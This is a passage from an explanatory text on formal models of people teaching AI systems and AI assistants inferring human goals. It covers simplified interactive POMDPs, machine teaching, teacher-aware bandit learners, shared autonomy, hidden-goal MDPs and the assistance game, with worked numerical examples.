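Much of the full model becomes unnecessary if teaching is a game of questions and answers. Let i be the learner, an AI system, and j the teacher, a person. The learner asks a question x and the teacher gives an answer y. The full belief update, with all its terms, was

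b′(s′, mⱼ′) ∝ Σ b(s, mⱼ) Σ Pr(aⱼ | mⱼ) T(s, aᵢ, aⱼ, s′) Oᵢ(s′, aᵢ, aⱼ, oᵢ) Σ Oⱼ(s′, aᵢ, aⱼ, oⱼ) τ(bⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ, bⱼ′)

First, suppose that there is no physical state. The word game has no tiger that might move, so s and the transition function T disappear:

b′(mⱼ′) ∝ Σ b(mⱼ) Σ Pr(aⱼ | mⱼ) Oᵢ(aᵢ, aⱼ, oᵢ) Σ Oⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ, oⱼ) τ(bⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ, bⱼ′)

Next, suppose that each side sees everything the other does. The learner no longer has to consider answers that the teacher might have given, because it knows which one it got. Nor does it have to consider what the teacher might have observed, because the teacher saw the question. Both inner sums shrink to a single term, and Oᵢ and Oⱼ drop out:

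b′(mⱼ′) ∝ Σ b(mⱼ) Pr(y | mⱼ) τ(bⱼ, y, x, bⱼ′)

In the general model, both agents act at the same time, so the teacher would have to choose an answer before seeing the question. If the agents take strict turns, the teacher can respond to the question, and Pr(y | mⱼ) becomes Pr(y | x, mⱼ).

Now suppose that the teacher knows the reward parameter θ, such as the target word, and that θ never changes. The teacher then has no uncertainty about the target. If the learner knows everything else about how the teacher chooses, the teacher's model consists of θ and a belief bⱼ about the learner:

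b′(θ, bⱼ′) ∝ Σ b(θ, bⱼ) Pr(y | x, θ, bⱼ) τ(bⱼ, y, x, bⱼ′)

The sum now covers only the beliefs that the teacher might have had about the learner. If the teacher also knows the learning rule, meaning how the learner turns answers into beliefs and chooses its questions, this sum disappears as well. The teacher can work out what the learner believes from h, the record of questions and answers up to the current question. This leaves

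b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(y | h, θ)

This is Bayes' rule for a quantity that doesn't change. It is as simple as the update in the single-agent tiger problem when the agent doesn't open a door.

The last two restrictions make it easier to calculate P(y | h, θ), the probability of an answer. If the nesting stops at a stated level, the learner can assume that the teacher plans for a learner who takes every answer at face value. The learner then has to solve only one planning problem for each possible θ.

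If the teacher and learner share one reward function, the learner also doesn't have to consider teachers with other motives. If it had to consider three possible motives for each of 100 possible target words, it would have 300 planning problems instead of 100.

| Restriction | What it removes | Everyday case where it is false |
|---|---|---|
| No physical state | The state s and the transition function T | A robot learns to cook while the pan is getting hotter |
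| Each side sees every action | The sums over possible actions and observations, and the functions Oᵢ and Oⱼ | A voice assistant mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" |
| Strict turns | The need to choose an answer before seeing the question | A user changes the subject while the assistant is still talking |
| The teacher knows θ, and θ is fixed | The teacher's uncertainty about the target, and changes in it | Someone finds out what kind of sofa they want by looking at sofas |
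| The teacher knows the learning rule | The sum over the teacher's beliefs about the learner, and the term τ | A listener skips a song without knowing what the music service will conclude |
| Nesting stops at a stated level | Further planning problems inside the teacher's problem | A user learns that an app reads hidden meanings into their ratings, and rates accordingly |
| One shared reward | Teachers with other motives | A seller tells a pricing assistant that a damaged car is in perfect condition |

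### Why public actions and a known learning rule matter most

If actions are public and the teacher knows the learning rule, the teacher can compute the learner's belief instead of estimating it. In the earlier example with "ship" and "camel", an assistant using the softmax choice rule with β = 1 raised its belief in "ship" to 0.73 after one yes. A second yes to an equally informative question would raise it to 0.88. If the person knows the starting belief and the rule, they can calculate the same values.

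If the person doesn't know whether the assistant uses β = 1 or β = 3, the assistant's belief after two answers could be 0.88 or 0.998. The assistant should ask another question at 0.88 but hardly needs to at 0.998. The person has to consider both values of β, and the assistant has to track how likely the person thinks each one is.

Hidden actions make this worse. Suppose a voice assistant sometimes mishears "yes" as "no" and never shows what it heard. After ten answers, there are 1,024 possible sequences it could have heard. With five possible learning rules, the person would have to consider up to 5,120 possible states of the assistant. A model of the person would then be a probability distribution over these states.

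The other restrictions don't make the problem smaller in the same way. For example, a physical state that both sides can see brings back the transition function but adds no uncertainty about anyone's beliefs.

But these two restrictions also rule out the exchanges that Woodward and Wood wanted. A teacher who always knows what the robot believes won't explain something it has already understood, so the robot has no reason to interrupt. If each side sees every action correctly, no one mishears an answer or misunderstands a question. Slips are still possible, but the robot needs a larger model to tell the teacher "that isn't what I asked".

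Designers can make the restrictions more realistic by showing users what a system has heard and how it will respond. Peltola and colleagues point out that an understandable and predictable system helps with statistical modelling as well as user experience, because a teacher must be able to model the learner to teach efficiently.

### How this compares with an interactive POMDP

Peltola and colleagues describe their model of a teacher and a learner as part of the interactive POMDP framework, but with different objectives, a different kind of interaction and no environment. They compare the two in terms of three "curses" that make interactive POMDPs hard to solve:

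- **Dimensionality:** the learner's belief doesn't have to cover the state of an environment, because the teacher and learner interact directly.
- **History:** the number of possible policies still grows exponentially with the planning horizon, but in most of their experiments the teacher plans only one step ahead.
- **Nestedness:** the nesting stops early, with a level-1 learner that models a level-0 teacher.

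The planning teacher is level 0, even though it chooses each answer for its effect on the learner, because it treats the learner as part of the environment. It predicts the learner's next question the way an agent in an ordinary MDP predicts how its environment will respond. The learner's beliefs are part of a known mechanism, so the teacher doesn't need to treat the learner as another agent that plans.

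If the learning rule is known, a level-1 learner can interpret the yes to "hammer", whereas in the general model only a level-2 assistant could.

If the teacher knows the learner's learning rule, the teaching problem becomes an ordinary MDP, in which the state is the record of questions and answers so far and the actions are the possible answers. After each answer, the learner updates its beliefs in a way the teacher can predict exactly, then chooses its next question. If that choice is partly random, the teacher knows the probability of each question but not which one will come. A teacher unsure of the learning rule would have to learn it during the interaction, and Peltola and colleagues suggest extending the model to cover this.

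The learner can also be unsure whether it has a planning teacher or a naive one, who answers each question at face value. In interactive POMDP terms, the naive teacher is a subintentional model. Considering both makes the learner more flexible without adding another level of nested beliefs.

However, stopping the nesting can make the teacher wrong about what the learner believes. The teacher in the model plans for a learner that takes answers at face value, and it calculates that learner's beliefs exactly. The real learner interprets the answers as the choices of a planning teacher, so it may draw stronger conclusions.

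### Taking turns with an assistant

In teaching, the learner asks and the teacher answers, but many assistants also change the task itself. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, model an assistant and a user who share a task. Each round has four steps:

1. The user observes part of the situation and updates their internal state, such as their beliefs.
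2. The user acts, which changes the task.
3. The assistant observes part of the situation and updates its own internal state.
4. The assistant acts, which changes the task again.

Gori and colleagues show that the turn-taking model is equivalent to a partially observable stochastic game, the general model of several agents with separate rewards. Such a game can represent turns by having one agent do nothing while the other moves. Taking turns therefore doesn't make the problem easy by itself, because each side can still have private observations and a hidden internal state.

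The problem becomes smaller if the designer already knows how one side behaves:

| | Assistant's policy known | Assistant's policy unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **User's policy known** | Simulate the interaction | Design the assistant, with an MDP or POMDP |
| **User's policy unknown** | Predict the user, with an MDP or POMDP | Solve for both together |

One of their examples is a tool that helps people move a cursor to a target on a screen. The user presses left or right, but presses the wrong one with probability ε, and the assistant decides how far the cursor moves. Suppose there is one target on each side, both equally likely, and ε = 0.1. A right press then raises the probability the assistant gives the right-hand target from 0.5 to 0.9. The assistant only has to solve a single-agent problem, because the designer has specified how the user behaves.

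The designer still thought about two agents when building the model. Gori and colleagues argue that this is better than treating the user as part of the environment from the start, because it makes the assumptions about the user explicit. But the solution depends on those assumptions, so if people learn to press differently once they notice how far the cursor jumps, the assistant will be planning with an outdated model of them. The paper's two worked examples used simulated users, so they don't test how real people would react.

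Gori and colleagues suggest a possible compromise: looking for efficient solutions to decentralized POMDPs in which both sides see each other's actions and the state and observations divide into separate parts. This would combine two of the restrictions in the table above, public actions and a shared reward. It could cover many interfaces, but they haven't shown that it is tractable. Seeing a user's actions still wouldn't reveal what the user believes unless the user's learning rule were known.

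### Deciding who takes the lead

Another approach leaves out nested beliefs and models the conditions under which people and AI systems hand control to each other. *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) applies this to mixed initiative, where either side can take the lead. The system plans when to act alone, ask for confirmation or let the person take over, taking into account how its choice will affect the person's later involvement.

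Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, set out a model of this kind in detail. The state includes the task, the current level of autonomy and how much attention the person is paying, all of which can affect what happens after a proposal. An attentive person considers the robot's proposal and accepts or rejects it, but if the person isn't attentive, the system may switch to a fallback. Shekhar and colleagues prove that the model is an ordinary MDP.

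They illustrate it with a choice between three bridges, where the immediate reward depends on who is driving:

| Bridge | Immediate reward if the person drives | Immediate reward if the robot drives | Later reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 10, with probability 0.8 |
| 2 | −15 | −40 | 150, with probability 0.99 |
| 3 | −15 | 20 | 112, with probability 0.9 |

The person is short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.2, so they prefer bridge 1, which is worth 15 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 16.6 to them. The robot has a discount factor of 0.99. If it drives, it will choose bridge 3, which is worth about 120.

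The best plan is for the person to drive over bridge 2, which is worth about 132 in the long run. The robot can suggest this, but if the person refuses, they will take bridge 1. With a probability ρ that the person accepts, the suggestion is worth

132ρ + 16.6(1 − ρ)

This is better than letting the robot drive if ρ is above about 0.90. The suggestion is worth about 126 if an attentive person accepts it with probability 0.95, but only about 40 if a distracted person accepts it with probability 0.2.

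The calculation uses the robot's discount factor if the person accepts and the person's if they refuse, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Using 0.99 throughout raises the value of a refusal to about 23, but lowers the threshold only to about 0.89.

Shekhar and colleagues also ran the model in a grid world with a simulated person. Just above bridge 2, the best advice was to go left when the person's attention was medium or lower, and to go down onto the bridge when it was high. The robot didn't need to represent what the person believed about the robot, because a formula gave the probability that the person would accept each suggestion.

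This keeps the model small, but the designer would have to add a variable for trust if, for example, a person accepts less advice after the robot has been wrong. The model also assumes that the robot can observe the person's attention. A driver watching the road may be thinking about something else, and if the robot has to infer the driver's attention from their behaviour, its problem is a POMDP again.

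## How does a learner work that asks questions and models its teacher?

Under the restrictions above, a learner needs only one formula to update its belief, P(y | h, θ). This is the probability that the teacher gives answer y after the record h of questions and answers so far, if the target is θ. Peltola and colleagues derive it in two steps. Building on the field of machine teaching, they first work out how a teacher should answer a literal learner, which takes every answer at face value. A second, teacher-aware learner then runs this calculation backwards to infer θ from the answer.

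### Machine teaching

Machine learning starts with data and looks for a model that fits them. Machine teaching starts with the model and looks for data that will lead a particular learner to it with as little effort as possible. The teacher chooses the data D that minimize

Risk(A(D)) + η × Cost(D)

where A(D) is what the learner concludes from the data, Risk measures how far this is from the target, Cost might be the number of examples, and η sets how much the cost matters.

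*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) shows how much a teacher can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a camera has to learn the light level at which to turn off its flash, to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

- If it sees examples at random light levels, it needs about 1,000 of them.
- If it chooses which light levels to ask about, it needs about 10, because each answer halves the range that is left.
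- If a teacher who knows the right level chooses the examples, it needs two, one just below that level and one just above.

The two examples are enough only because the teacher knows that the camera will put the boundary somewhere between them. In general, the best lesson depends on how the learner learns. Suppose a learner has to find the slope of a line through the origin, and the true slope is 2. One point, x = 1 and y = 2, would be enough for a learner that simply fits the data. But many learning algorithms deliberately shrink their estimates towards zero, and one of these might calculate y ÷ 1.5 and get 1.33. To teach it a slope of 2, the teacher has to claim that y is 3.

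So the best way to teach something true can be to say something false. The person who says yes to "hammer" to steer an assistant towards "violin" is doing this.

Zhu and colleagues note that in most work on machine teaching, the learner doesn't know that anyone is teaching it. The same mathematics describes attackers who tamper with a spam filter's training data to get their messages through.

### A learner that chooses its own questions

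In the examples above, the teacher chooses the data. A person using a search assistant or a recommendation system usually can't choose it, because the system decides what to ask and the person can only answer. Peltola and colleagues study this case.

The learner is a multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. It repeatedly picks one of K options, receives a reward of 1 or 0, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. In the word game, the options are words, and a yes counts as 1.

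Each option has a list of numbers, x, that describes its features, and similar words have similar lists. The literal learner assumes that the answer is yes with probability

σ(x · θ), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z))

x · θ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight in θ, and σ turns this sum into a probability. Because the options share θ, an answer about "harbour" also gives the learner information about "sailor".

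The learner has to balance asking about words that already look promising against trying words it knows little about. Peltola and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws one possible θ at random from its current belief and asks about the best word for that θ. If the learner is 60% sure that "ship" is the best word, it asks about "ship" with 60% probability. It explores less as it becomes more certain.

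### The teacher's problem

A naive teacher answers yes with the probability in the formula above. A planning teacher solves the Markov decision process from the previous section, where the states are histories of questions and answers and the actions are the possible answers. The teacher's reward is x · θ for the option the learner is asking about, so it gets a higher reward when the learner asks about relevant options.

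Peltola and colleagues give an example with ten options in a row. The chance of a reward has a low peak towards one end and a higher peak towards the other. The learner starts with option 6, which lies between the peaks and has a 6% chance of a reward. A naive teacher will almost certainly say no. A planning teacher will say yes, because this makes the learner more likely to try an option near the higher peak next.

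The same approach works when the learner has to classify things instead of finding the best one. In a simulation with 4,898 white wines, the learner asked whether particular wines were above a certain quality. The teacher looked one step ahead when choosing its answers, which could be false. After about 20 answers, the learner classified new wines almost as accurately as a model trained on true answers about all 2,000 wines the learner could have asked about.

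### Working backwards from an answer

The teacher-aware learner assumes that it has a planning teacher who follows the softmax choice rule. For a teacher who looks only one step ahead, the probability of an answer is

P(y | h, θ) = exp(β θ · x̄(y)) ÷ [exp(β θ · x̄(yes)) + exp(β θ · x̄(no))]

where x̄(y) is the average of the options' features, weighted by how likely the literal learner is to ask about each option after answer y. The relevance of the current option doesn't appear in the formula. The learner has already asked about it, so the teacher can no longer affect that part of the reward.

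The teacher-aware learner therefore treats an answer as the teacher's choice between two possible next questions. If the learner would ask about "guitar" after a yes to "hammer" and about "horse" after a no, it takes a yes to mean that the teacher prefers "guitar" as the next question.

For a worked example, take two options with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two hypotheses that the learner thinks equally likely:

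- θ = (1, 0): only option 1 is relevant.
- θ = (0, 1): only option 2 is relevant.

The learner asks about option 1. After a yes, the literal learner would next pick option 1 with probability 0.7 and option 2 with probability 0.3. After a no, these probabilities would be reversed. The teacher's β is 5.

If θ = (1, 0), a yes is worth 0.7 to the teacher and a no is worth 0.3, so the teacher says yes with probability

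exp(5 × 0.7) ÷ [exp(5 × 0.7) + exp(5 × 0.3)] = 0.88

If θ = (0, 1), the values are reversed and the probability of a yes is 0.12. When the teacher says yes, the teacher-aware learner's belief in the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.88) ÷ (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

A literal learner uses the other formula. It expects a yes with probability σ(1) = 0.73 if option 1 is relevant and σ(0) = 0.5 if it isn't, so its belief rises only to

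0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.5) = 0.59

The probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 are round numbers for illustration. If the literal learner used Thompson sampling with just these two hypotheses, it would pick option 1 with probability 0.59 after a yes and 0.35 after a no. The teacher's answer would then affect the next question less, and the teacher-aware learner would reach 0.77 instead of 0.88.

Much of the extra confidence comes from β. With β = 1 and the original probabilities, the teacher-aware learner would reach only 0.60, about the same as the literal learner. With a very large β, a single answer is enough to make it nearly certain.

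### If the teacher isn't planning

If the person is actually a naive teacher, the right belief after one yes is 0.59, but the teacher-aware learner still has a belief of 0.88. It will be wrong in 41% of such cases, although its belief implies an error rate of only 12%.

More answers can make this worse. For simplicity, suppose the learner keeps asking about option 1 and the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 don't change. If option 2 is relevant, a naive teacher will say yes to option 1 half the time, so it will give six or more yeses in ten answers 38% of the time. After six yeses and four noes, the teacher-aware learner is 98% sure of the wrong hypothesis.

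Peltola and colleagues therefore give the learner a mixture of the two models:

P(y | h, θ, α) = (1 − α) × P_naive(y | θ) + α × P_planning(y | h, θ)

The weight α is the share of answers that come from planning. The learner doesn't know α, so it starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely and learns α together with θ. The table shows each learner's belief that option 1 is the relevant one.

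| Answers about option 1 | Literal learner | Teacher-aware learner | Learner with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 3 yes | 0.76 | 0.998 | 0.93 |
| 9 yes, 1 no | 0.94 | over 0.999 | 0.995 |
| 6 yes, 4 no | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.57 |

If option 1 were relevant, a planning teacher would give about nine yeses and one no. After those answers, the mixture learner is nearly as confident as the purely teacher-aware learner. After six yeses and four noes, it stays close to the literal learner. A planning teacher would rarely contradict itself so often, so the mixture learner's average estimate of α falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

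The mixture protects the learner only against the kinds of teacher it includes, and it doesn't include, for example, a teacher who says yes to everything. It also assumes that α stays the same for the whole interaction, so it doesn't fit a teacher who answers literally at first and starts to steer the system after working out how it reacts.

People make similar adjustments when they interpret instructions. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), people and language models followed instructions from two speakers. One speaker left out only what a listener could infer, and the other was strictly literal. Both people and models were less confident about an incomplete instruction when it came from the literal speaker. The difference was largest for people, compared with 0.6 points for GPT and 0.28 for Gemini on a scale from 1 to 4. When an instruction was complete, the models' confidence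 was the same for both speakers.

### Keeping the calculation small

Solving the teacher's planning problem for many values of θ after every answer takes a lot of computation, so Peltola and colleagues use several shortcuts.

The most important simplification is to assume that the teacher looks only one step ahead. The paper also considers this realistic, because people are unlikely to predict what a system will do many questions from now.

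For longer horizons, the number of possible futures quickly becomes too large. With K options and T steps, there are K^T sequences of questions to consider for each first answer, or 100 million with 100 options and four steps.

They solve this by replacing all the possible next questions with a single "virtual arm", an invented option whose features are the average of the real ones. In the worked example, a yes leads to option 1 with probability 0.7 and to option 2 with probability 0.3, so the virtual arm has the features (0.7, 0.3). Only the answers then branch. Since the first answer is given, there are T − 1 further answers with two possibilities each, giving 2^(T−1) sequences. For four steps, that is eight sequences instead of 100 million.

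Averaging is exact when the teacher looks one step ahead, because the teacher's reward is a weighted sum of the features. When the teacher looks further ahead, averaging is still exact if the learner picks its questions without randomness. Otherwise it is an approximation, because the simulated learner gets answers about options that don't exist.

The program can also save computation by simulating the literal learner's reactions once and reusing the results for every θ that the teacher-aware learner considers. This works because the literal learner doesn't know θ, so its questions depend only on the answers it has received.

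Even with these methods, the program still has a lot to calculate. It also has to estimate how likely Thompson sampling is to pick each option, and it approximates the learner's belief about θ with a normal distribution.

### Simulated teachers and learners

Peltola and colleagues tested all the combinations of teacher and learner in a simulated word game. In each of 100 repetitions, they drew 100 words at random and made one of them the target. The learner could ask 30 questions.

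The chance of a literal yes depends on a word's similarity to the target, which ranges from 0 for unrelated words to 1 for the target itself. Under the formula used, a naive teacher says yes to the target 98% of the time, to a word with a similarity of 0.5 half the time, and to an unrelated word 2% of the time. Most words are unrelated to the target, so a literal learner mostly hears no and learns little from it.

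They measured how much reward the learner collected and how well it ranked the words by relevance. Compared with a naive teacher and a literal learner, the results were as follows:

| | Literal learner | Teacher-aware learner | Learner with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive teacher** | (baseline) | much worse | about the same |
| **Planning teacher** | better | best | about as good as the best |

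A planning teacher therefore helps even if the learner knows nothing about planning, and helps more if it does. Learning suffers when a teacher-aware learner has a naive teacher. The mixture avoids most of this loss and does nearly as well as the teacher-aware learner when the teacher does plan.

Teachers who planned three or four steps ahead did noticeably better than those who planned one. Peltola and colleagues found similar results with 500 words instead of 100, and with data on wines and leaf shapes. When they made more of the words relevant, a planning teacher helped a literal learner less, because literal answers were then more informative.

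The simulations were favourable to the teacher-aware learner in one respect, because the teacher had a β of 20 and the learner assumed exactly that value. In the worked example, a β of 20 would move the learner's belief from 0.5 to 0.9997 after one answer. When Peltola and colleagues simulated less reliable teachers, the results were worse, even though the learner still knew the right β.

### Ten people and twenty words

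Peltola and colleagues then replaced the simulated teacher with ten university students and researchers. Each round of the word game had up to 15 questions, and each of the 20 words was the target once. Every participant played with both a literal learner and one that used the mixture, in random order and without knowing which was which.

To make the questions less random, the researchers replaced Thompson sampling with Bayes-UCB, a rule that picks the option with the highest plausible reward. The planning teacher in the mixture looked one step ahead. Participants got a cinema ticket, and a second one if they helped the system find the target quickly enough.

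The learner with the mixture collected more reward on average, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions (p < 0.01).

With ten people, a two-sided paired test gives a p-value this low only if the average difference is at least about as large as the standard deviation of the differences. The effect in this group was therefore large. Each participant's score was also an average over 20 rounds, so it is more reliable than a score from a single game. But small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size, and university students and researchers may be better than most people at guessing how such a system works.

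The task was also easy. A system that asked about the words in random order without repeating any would reach the target within 15 questions in three out of four rounds. The mixture was useful because it reached the target sooner. The study can't show whether it would also help in a search through thousands of documents, or when people aren't sure what they are looking for.

It is less clear why the mixture helped. The planning model assumes that the teacher can calculate how likely the learner is to ask each question next. The participants saw only the questions and typed "y" or "n", so they could have had at most a rough idea of this. Perhaps they steered the learner in a way the model captured well enough. Or they may have answered literally but more consistently than the literal learner expected. In that case, a learner that drew stronger conclusions would have done better even without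 any steering.

One way to find out would be to fit several models to each person's answers. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) does this with language models that teach a simulated learner to navigate a network of paths. The candidate models include a teacher that infers what the learner knows from its route, one that ignores the route, and simple rules of thumb that don't involve the learner.

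Such a comparison matters because people may depart from the planning model in regular ways. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that the mismatch between how people want to teach and how robots learn is systematic rather than random. The softmax choice rule models every departure from the best answer as random error, so it would misrepresent a habit that many people share.

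### Learning from what the teacher didn't choose

Peltola and colleagues' learner interprets a teacher's yes-or-no answers. Teachers often have more than two options, and many AI systems learn by adjusting large numbers of parameters in small steps instead of keeping a probability for every hypothesis. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea of modeling the teacher to such learners.

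In each round of this setting, both sides see a random batch of examples, typically 20, and the teacher picks the one that should bring the learner closest to the target. The learner doesn't ask questions, but it reports its current prediction for each example because the teacher can't see its parameters.

A literal learner makes an ordinary gradient step, which changes its parameters ν in the direction that reduces its error on the chosen example:

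ν′ = ν − η g

where g is the gradient for that example and η sets the size of the step. The teacher-aware learner adds a second term:

ν′ = ν − η g − 2βη² (g − ḡ)

Here, ḡ is the average gradient over the whole batch, with each example weighted by the probability the learner assigns to the teacher picking it. If the chosen example would move the learner in a different direction from the others, the learner infers that the teacher picked it for that reason and moves further in that direction.

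For example, if there is a single parameter, with η = 0.1 and β = 10, the chosen example might have a gradient of −3 when the average gradient is −1. The literal learner raises its parameter by 0.3. The teacher-aware learner adds another 2 × 10 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.4, for a total of 0.7. With β = 0, the learner assumes the teacher picked at random, so the extra term is zero.

Yuan and colleagues prove that, with a large enough β, the teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress in a round as a literal one if two conditions hold. The chosen example must be the best one by the learner's own estimate, and it must bring the learner closer to the target than the runner-up would. The theorem doesn't establish how much faster the teacher-aware learner will be, and the learner can't check the second condition because it doesn't know the target.

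In simulations, the teacher-aware learner was faster than the literal learner at several tasks, including recognizing images, simplifying equations and inferring the rewards on a map. It still did better when it compared the chosen example with only one that the teacher had passed over. It could also learn from a hostile teacher who always picked the least helpful example, if it knew the teacher was hostile and used a negative β. A literal learner with the same teacher hardly improved.

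They also had 20 students teach both kinds of learner about five small maps with good, bad and neutral squares. In each round, ten arrows appeared on the map, and the student picked the one that showed the learner the most useful move. The teacher-aware learner estimated the true rewards more accurately and collected more reward than the other learner (p < 0.01).

The students could see the learner's current estimate of every reward, which is much of the information the model assumes a teacher has. Participants in Peltola and colleagues' study had to guess it. Positive results under both conditions are encouraging, but both studies are small and compare the teacher-aware learner only with a literal one.

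The learner did less well with the students than with a simulated teacher. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the students with a teacher that picked arrows at random, the teacher-aware learner lost its advantage and its results varied much more, because it treated the random choices as informative. Unlike Peltola and colleagues' learner, it has no mixture to fall back on. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how systems learn from people who correct their image labels, likewise warns that modelling the teacher isn't automatically better than treating the examples as ordinary data.

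Yuan and colleagues call their teacher-aware learner level 2 rather than level 1 because they count the literal learner as a level of its own, but the nesting is the same as in Peltola and colleagues' model. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also stops at a robot that interprets the actions of a person who is teaching a literal robot, and reports that this is enough to reach an optimal equilibrium in the class of problems it studies.

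### When the teacher's picture of the learner is out of date

All these models assume that the teacher knows what a literal learner would believe by now. But if several people teach the same system, each of them sees only part of what it has been taught. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that learns to set the table. One family member teaches it about forks on Monday, and another corrects where it puts the mugs on Thursday. The first then teaches it where the mugs go, without knowing that it has already learned this.

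In their model, the teacher shows the robot two arrangements of objects and says which is better. Each comparison rules out some of the reward functions the robot still considers possible. Mirenzi and Admoni measure this reduction in bits, where one bit rules out half of the possibilities and two bits rule out three quarters.

A robot that picks its own pairs to ask about can't gain more than one bit per answer on average, because it doesn't know what the answer will be. Suppose it picks a pair for which one answer would rule out three quarters of the possibilities and the other would rule out a quarter. It has a 25% chance of gaining 2 bits and a 75% chance of gaining about 0.4, for an average of about 0.8 bits. A teacher who knows the answer can pick a pair from which the robot is certain to gain 2 bits.

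The teacher can do this only with an accurate idea of what the robot has already ruled out. Mirenzi and Admoni's robot therefore models what each teacher thinks the robot knows. At the start of a teacher's turn, it shows the teacher a pair of its own, chosen to correct as much of that teacher's misunderstanding as possible. Mirenzi and Admoni compare this with a simpler statement that summarizes what the robot believes, without adapting to the teacher.

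In simulations, four teachers took turns of two rounds each. The number of rounds that the robot needed grew in proportion to the number of features in the reward function. For 20 features, their figures work out as follows:

| Who chooses the pairs | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| The robot | 32 |
| Teachers who always know what the robot believes | 16 |
| Teachers who miss each other's lessons | 22 |
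| The same teachers, with statements chosen to correct them | 19 |

Teachers with out-of-date knowledge lost over a third of their advantage, and the robot's corrections restored about half of what they lost. With 20 or more features, the simpler statements were no better than no statements.

In one study, 101 people taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup. They took turns with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot's final belief was closer to the true reward with the targeted statements than with no statements (d_z = 0.30) or with the simpler ones (d_z = 0.24). In the participants' own rounds, the targeted statements helped more than no statements, but not significantly more than the simpler ones.

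These effects are small, and the robot had to assume that people take in each statement and update their picture of the robot just as it would itself. Participants also did rounds where the robot chose the pairs, but Mirenzi and Admoni didn't analyse those. So it remains open whether real people, unlike simulated teachers, teach a robot faster by choosing the pairs than by answering its questions.

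## What is gained by assuming that the person knows the goal and the AI shares it?

In the word game, the person's answers serve only to teach. Many assistants, however, have to help with a task while still learning what it is. If someone starts chopping tomatoes, a kitchen robot has to choose between fetching bread and fetching spinach before it knows whether they are making soup or salad. This problem becomes much smaller than a full interactive POMDP if we assume that the person knows the goal and that the AI system has no goal except the person's.

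### When only the goal is hidden

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) models such situations as a hidden-goal Markov decision process. A person picks one goal from a finite set, such as a folder to open or a dish to cook. The person and the assistant then take turns acting until they reach the goal or run out of time. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, so only the goal is hidden from the assistant.

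The model includes the person's policy π(a | s, g), the probability that they take action a in state s if their goal is g. Each action is evidence about the goal, and the assistant updates its belief with

b′(g) ∝ b(g) × π(a | s, g)

The person's policy depends only on the state and the goal, though it doesn't have to be a good policy. The person never chooses an action because of what the assistant believes, so the assistant needs no nested beliefs.

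Even so, the problem is as hard as a general POMDP in the worst case. Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether an assistant can earn a given reward in a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a completely predictable effect on the world. An ordinary POMDP becomes easier under that condition, but here the person's choices can still be random. The cases that make the problem this hard are unusual ones in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

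Fern and colleagues therefore define a narrower class, the helper-action Markov decision process. For every action the person might take, the assistant has a matching helper action, such as opening the door the person is about to walk through or offering a shortcut to the folder they are about to click on. If the offer suits the person's goal, they always accept it, and the pair earns 1 point. If it doesn't, they carry on as they would have alone and lose nothing.

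Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete, but a simple policy that doesn't plan ahead or try to gather information performs nearly as well as the best one. Under this policy, the assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done so far. At each step, it makes the offer most likely to suit the person, given the starting probabilities of the goals on the list.

Its regret is the number of points it loses compared with an assistant that knows the goal, which is the same as the number of offers the person turns down. On average, this is at most the entropy of the starting probabilities:

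H = Σ p(g) × log₂(1 ÷ p(g))

Each rejected offer removes at least half of the remaining probability. When the person turns down an offer, the assistant can rule out every goal that the offer would have suited. The remaining goals must all suit what the person did instead. Their total probability can't exceed that of the goals just ruled out, or the assistant would have offered that instead. After n rejections, at most 1/2ⁿ of the probability is left. The true goal is always among the remaining goals, so a goal that started with a probability of 1/8 can lead to at most three rejections.

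With 1,000 equally likely folders, the assistant makes at most nine wrong offers, however long the search takes. With four folders whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, it makes at most 1.75 wrong offers on average. If the assistant doesn't know these probabilities and treats all four folders as equally likely, the limit rises only to 2. Fern and colleagues also give a case where the number of wrong offers is at least half of log₂ of the number of goals for every assistant, so no policy can do much better in general.

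The guarantee depends on people accepting every useful offer. If someone ignores a shortcut that would have helped, the assistant permanently rules out their true goal. For more realistic tasks, Fern and colleagues use the belief update above, which lowers a goal's probability without ruling it out as long as π allows for mistakes. They combine it with short-sighted choices and sometimes a little planning. In two simple computer games, the resulting assistants substantially reduced the work people had to do.

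### The assistance game

A person who wants help has a reason to make their goal clear, but a fixed policy can't respond to that reason. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat the person as a second player. Their assistance game has these parts:

- S, a set of physical states that both players can see;
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and the robot;
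- T(s, a_H, a_R, s′), the transition function;
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters;
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), a single reward that both players receive;
- P₀(s, θ), the probabilities of the starting state and of θ, which both players know;
- γ, the discount factor.

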